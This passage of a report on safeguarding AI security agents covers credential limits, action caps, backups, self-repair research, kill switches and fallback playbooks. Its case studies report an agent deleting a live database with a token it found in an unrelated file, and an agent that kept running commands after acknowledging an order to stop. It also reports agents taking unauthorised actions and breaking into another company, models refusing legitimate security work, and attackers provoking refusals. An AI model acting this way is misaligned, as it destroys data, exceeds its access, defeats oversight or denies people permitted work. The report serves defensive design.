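|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Sales and messages in the meantime | Duty technician, in a minute | The rule also blocks the technician's connection to the firewall. |
| Isolate a laptop | The owner's working time | Security team, in minutes | The isolation also cuts the security product's own connection. |
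| Disable an account | Missed payments and failed jobs | An administrator, in minutes | The account belongs to the only administrator on duty. |
| Reinstall a server | Evidence, and data newer than the backup | IT staff, in hours | The backup was on the same server. |
| Delete a database | Everything newer than the last separate copy | Database staff or the cloud provider, in hours or days | The agent's credential also deletes the copies. |

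### Facebook's outage of October 2021

The change that caused Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 also disabled the means of reversing it. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity instead took down all of its connections. Facebook had a tool that checks such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

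The servers that translate Facebook's website names into addresses then automatically stopped announcing the routes to them, which made things worse because the rest of the internet couldn't find Facebook. Engineers had lost both their normal remote access and their out-of-band access, a separate connection kept for emergencies. They had to restore the network on site, as BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* recounts. Even there the work was slow, because Facebook had designed its routers to be hard to modify, according to a passage quoted in *FB Outage AAR I*, a discussion among network engineers.

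Nearly all of this comes from Facebook's own account, which no independent investigation has tested. Experts who spoke to Communications of the ACM didn't think the bug was the main cause. One was alarmed that a single checking tool could be the only safeguard against a command causing a global outage.

The outage did not involve AI, but an agent with permission to change routers could run the same command. An emergency route for administrators should therefore share as little as possible with the main network, including its cables, name servers and the server that checks passwords. To confirm that the route is independent, staff have to disconnect part of the main network in a planned test and see whether they can still get in, because a login on an ordinary day can succeed even if the route relies on the main network.

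### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It wasn't a security agent, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

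The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. This required a token, a kind of password for software, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove website domains, without realising that it also allowed deleting volumes. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, so the agent's single command deleted the live database, in nine seconds according to Crane.

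Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Both accounts agree on the command and that the token had too much access, but they disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane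 says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Each had a reason to blame the other, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product.

Companies can't count on a rescue like this. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but they couldn't undo a deletion if software sent the command directly, as an agent was most likely to do. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48 hours now apply to both. That would have been enough for Crane, who noticed at once, but a company that is closed for the 64 hours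 from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday could notice too late.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the command. The firmer evidence is that the agent's instructions included rules against destructive commands and those rules did not prevent the deletion.

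A security agent could fail in the same way more easily. It has access to live systems by design, searches files where people leave credentials, and reads text that attackers wrote, and its job may include deleting things.

### Permissions, caps and backups

The PocketOS token would have been harmless if it could only change domains, or if it had expired. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for privileged actions only when the agent needs them and letting them expire when the job is done. If an agent changes the firewall four times a day and needs 15 minutes each time, temporary credentials are valid for a total of one hour a day, and a copy left in a file soon stops working.

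An organisation also has to look for credentials it never meant to give the agent. In interim advice published in August 2026, the NCSC counts every key and logged-in session available to an agent as part of the agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A separate program can limit this damage by adding the credential to each permitted request, so that the agent never holds it. The agencies would also bar agents from changing their own permissions.

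Caps on the number of actions limit the damage when permitted actions go wrong. An agent that isolates a laptop every two seconds could isolate 900 in the half hour before somebody intervenes. With a cap of ten an hour, it would isolate ten. The details matter:

- The cap should count the machines affected, not the commands, because one command can isolate a whole group. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, which no hourly limit on commands would have stopped.
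- It should cover any 60-minute period. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can isolate ten laptops at 1:59 and ten more at 2:01.
- Reaching the cap should wake somebody who can raise it. Ransomware may really have infected 300 laptops, or an attacker may have staged ten false alarms to use up the allowance before starting the real attack.

Backups protect data only if the agent can't delete or overwrite them. It can be allowed to create them, but they should be kept in a separate account with its own credentials. The interval between backups determines how much data is lost for good. With nightly backups, a deletion at a random time means losing 12 hours of data on average. Crane's three-month gap shows why staff should also check which copies they can restore.

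### Having the agent repair its own mistakes

Some research goes beyond limiting agents and tries to make them repair the harm they cause. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system in which each rule names a tool, describes a harmful result in plain language and gives a remedy. After using that tool, the agent checks whether the harmful result has occurred. If it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, for example, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

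Xiao and colleagues gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent running on GPT-5. The totals below add up their results by type of risk.

| Agent | Harmful incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 considered repairable |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The detection rates are high, but 445 of the 567 coding incidents (78%) were of types that can't be repaired, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. AIR could only try to prevent those from happening again. It wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because it checks for harm after the command has run. With the coding agents, that check took about seven seconds and a repair about ten more.

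AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks. This is consistent with a long-run rate of up to 3.5%, by the rule for clean trials given earlier, or about ten needless interventions for an agent that does 300 tasks a day. AIR also made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for the main test. When GPT-5 wrote them, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and some rules required the agent to restore deleted files without a copy to restore them from.

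In AIR, the agent that caused the harm also judges whether harm occurred and carries out the repair. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but an agent misled by an attacker's text may report high confidence. AIR could be useful for small, repairable mistakes on a network where something else enforces the limits.

### The emergency stop

The NCSC's August advice followed several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough,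 so organisations should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

Cutting all three matters because an agent may have started helpers on other machines that keep running after the main process ends. In *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents*, a post on a personal website, Callahan recommends a stop that covers all linked tasks, including automatic retries.

The roles set out earlier include someone who can stop the agent. For a defensive agent, that should be anyone on security duty, but only the owner should be able to restart it. A needless stop does little harm if playbooks take over, but the network may be lost while an analyst tries to find a director at 3 a.m. to approve a stop. The NCSC suggests running agents in office hours at first, when more people can supervise them. Attackers often prefer nights and weekends, so playbooks would have to cover those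 hours during the trial.

A stop that relies on the agent's cooperation isn't dependable. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the Cursor agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. The stop should work from a console the agent can't access and disable the agent's account at the server that issues its credentials. Some services keep accepting a credential until it expires, so an agent that acts every two seconds could take 450 more actions if its credential has 15 minutes left. Cutting the agent's network connection prevents those actions.

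Nobody can react in time to prevent a nine-second deletion, so some stops have to be automatic. Fixed rules could suspend the agent when it reaches a cap or tries to contact a machine outside its assignment. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI's design uses another AI system to monitor the agents. Axios also points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. A company can stop its own defensive agent more easily because it controls the agent's credentials and the firewall between the agent and everything else.

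The system needs a plan for changes left half finished when someone stops the agent. If the agent has added a blocking rule to only seven of the company's twelve firewalls, the other five offices are still open to the attacker. It might also have changed the password for the payroll database without yet giving the new one to the payroll program. The separate code that carries out the agent's requests should finish or reverse each group of related changes as a unit and keep a list of unfinished jobs for staff. It should never interrupt a patch installation if that could leave the machine unable to start.

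Stopping the agent shouldn't automatically undo everything it did. If a stop released every isolated laptop, an attacker could get back in just by provoking one. Isolated machines can stay isolated until a person has looked at them, and temporary firewall rules will expire under the limits already set. Other programs may be waiting for the agent's answers. *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*, from Arthur, which sells tools for managing agents, advises finding out what depends on an agent before stopping it, and passing waiting requests to a person.

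### When the AI defender disappears

The organisation may also lose its agent when it needs it, possibly without warning. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, late evening in Britain, to stop foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order applied immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

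The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) rounds this to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. At the breakout times described earlier, even one day without a defender would have been too long.

Anthropic understood that the government issued the order because someone could get around the model's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this was everyday defensive work that other models could also do. The government's letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. If it is right, security teams in particular should worry that restrictions meant to keep AI from attackers can take it away from defenders first.

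The restored models came with new safeguards and access rules, so McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. A security agent built on Fable 5 might therefore have had a different model making some of its decisions, in which case its earlier test results would no longer have applied.

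A model can also refuse security work while the service is running normally. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of the tasks set by Wang and colleagues. Evidence of an attack contains the same commands and malicious code as a request for help with one, so a model may refuse more often during real intrusions than at other times. An attacker could try to cause a refusal by leaving alarming text in the logs.

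The third way to lose the agent is to lose the network connection to it. Most large models run in the provider's data centres, so an attacker who cuts the company's internet connection also cuts off the agent. The company may also cut the connection itself, as Co-op did in one zone. Hosting a model on the company's own machines avoids depending on the provider and the connection, but it requires suitable hardware, which an intruder might also reach. The strictest level in the NCSC's scheme for restricting agents' networks also uses a local model, but to keep the agent contained.

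Switching to another provider's model is a reasonable backup if the company has tested it in advance. The design by Tsegai and colleagues performed so differently across models that an untested substitute could be much worse than a playbook.

### Playbooks and staff who still practise

The dependable fallback is a set of fixed playbooks that run on the company's own systems and never call a model. They need their own credentials, because otherwise the emergency stop would disable them along with the agent. Ordinary software should send the agent a simple test question every minute or so. If the agent refuses or gives no usable answer, the software should hand the agent's work to the playbooks.

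While the agent is offline, people have to handle whatever the playbooks don't cover. Suppose the agent normally investigates 300 alerts a day and an analyst needs an hour for each. Replacing it would take more than 37 eight-hour shifts a day. Six analysts working one shift each could handle 48 alerts a day, leaving a backlog of more than 4,500 after 18 days. The company should decide beforehand which alerts they would take first. It can also set the playbooks to isolate machines on weaker evidence during this time, as long as the cap on isolations still applies.

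Analysts who only approve an agent's proposals may forget how to investigate without one. Facebook's engineers had rehearsed major failures before the October 2021 outage, and the company later said the drills helped it recover. A security team can rehearse by triggering the agent's emergency stop during one ordinary shift each month, without telling the analysts which shift it will be. The drill tests both the stop and the playbooks, and the team can record how long the agent kept acting after the stop and how long people took to contain a staged intrusion without the agent.
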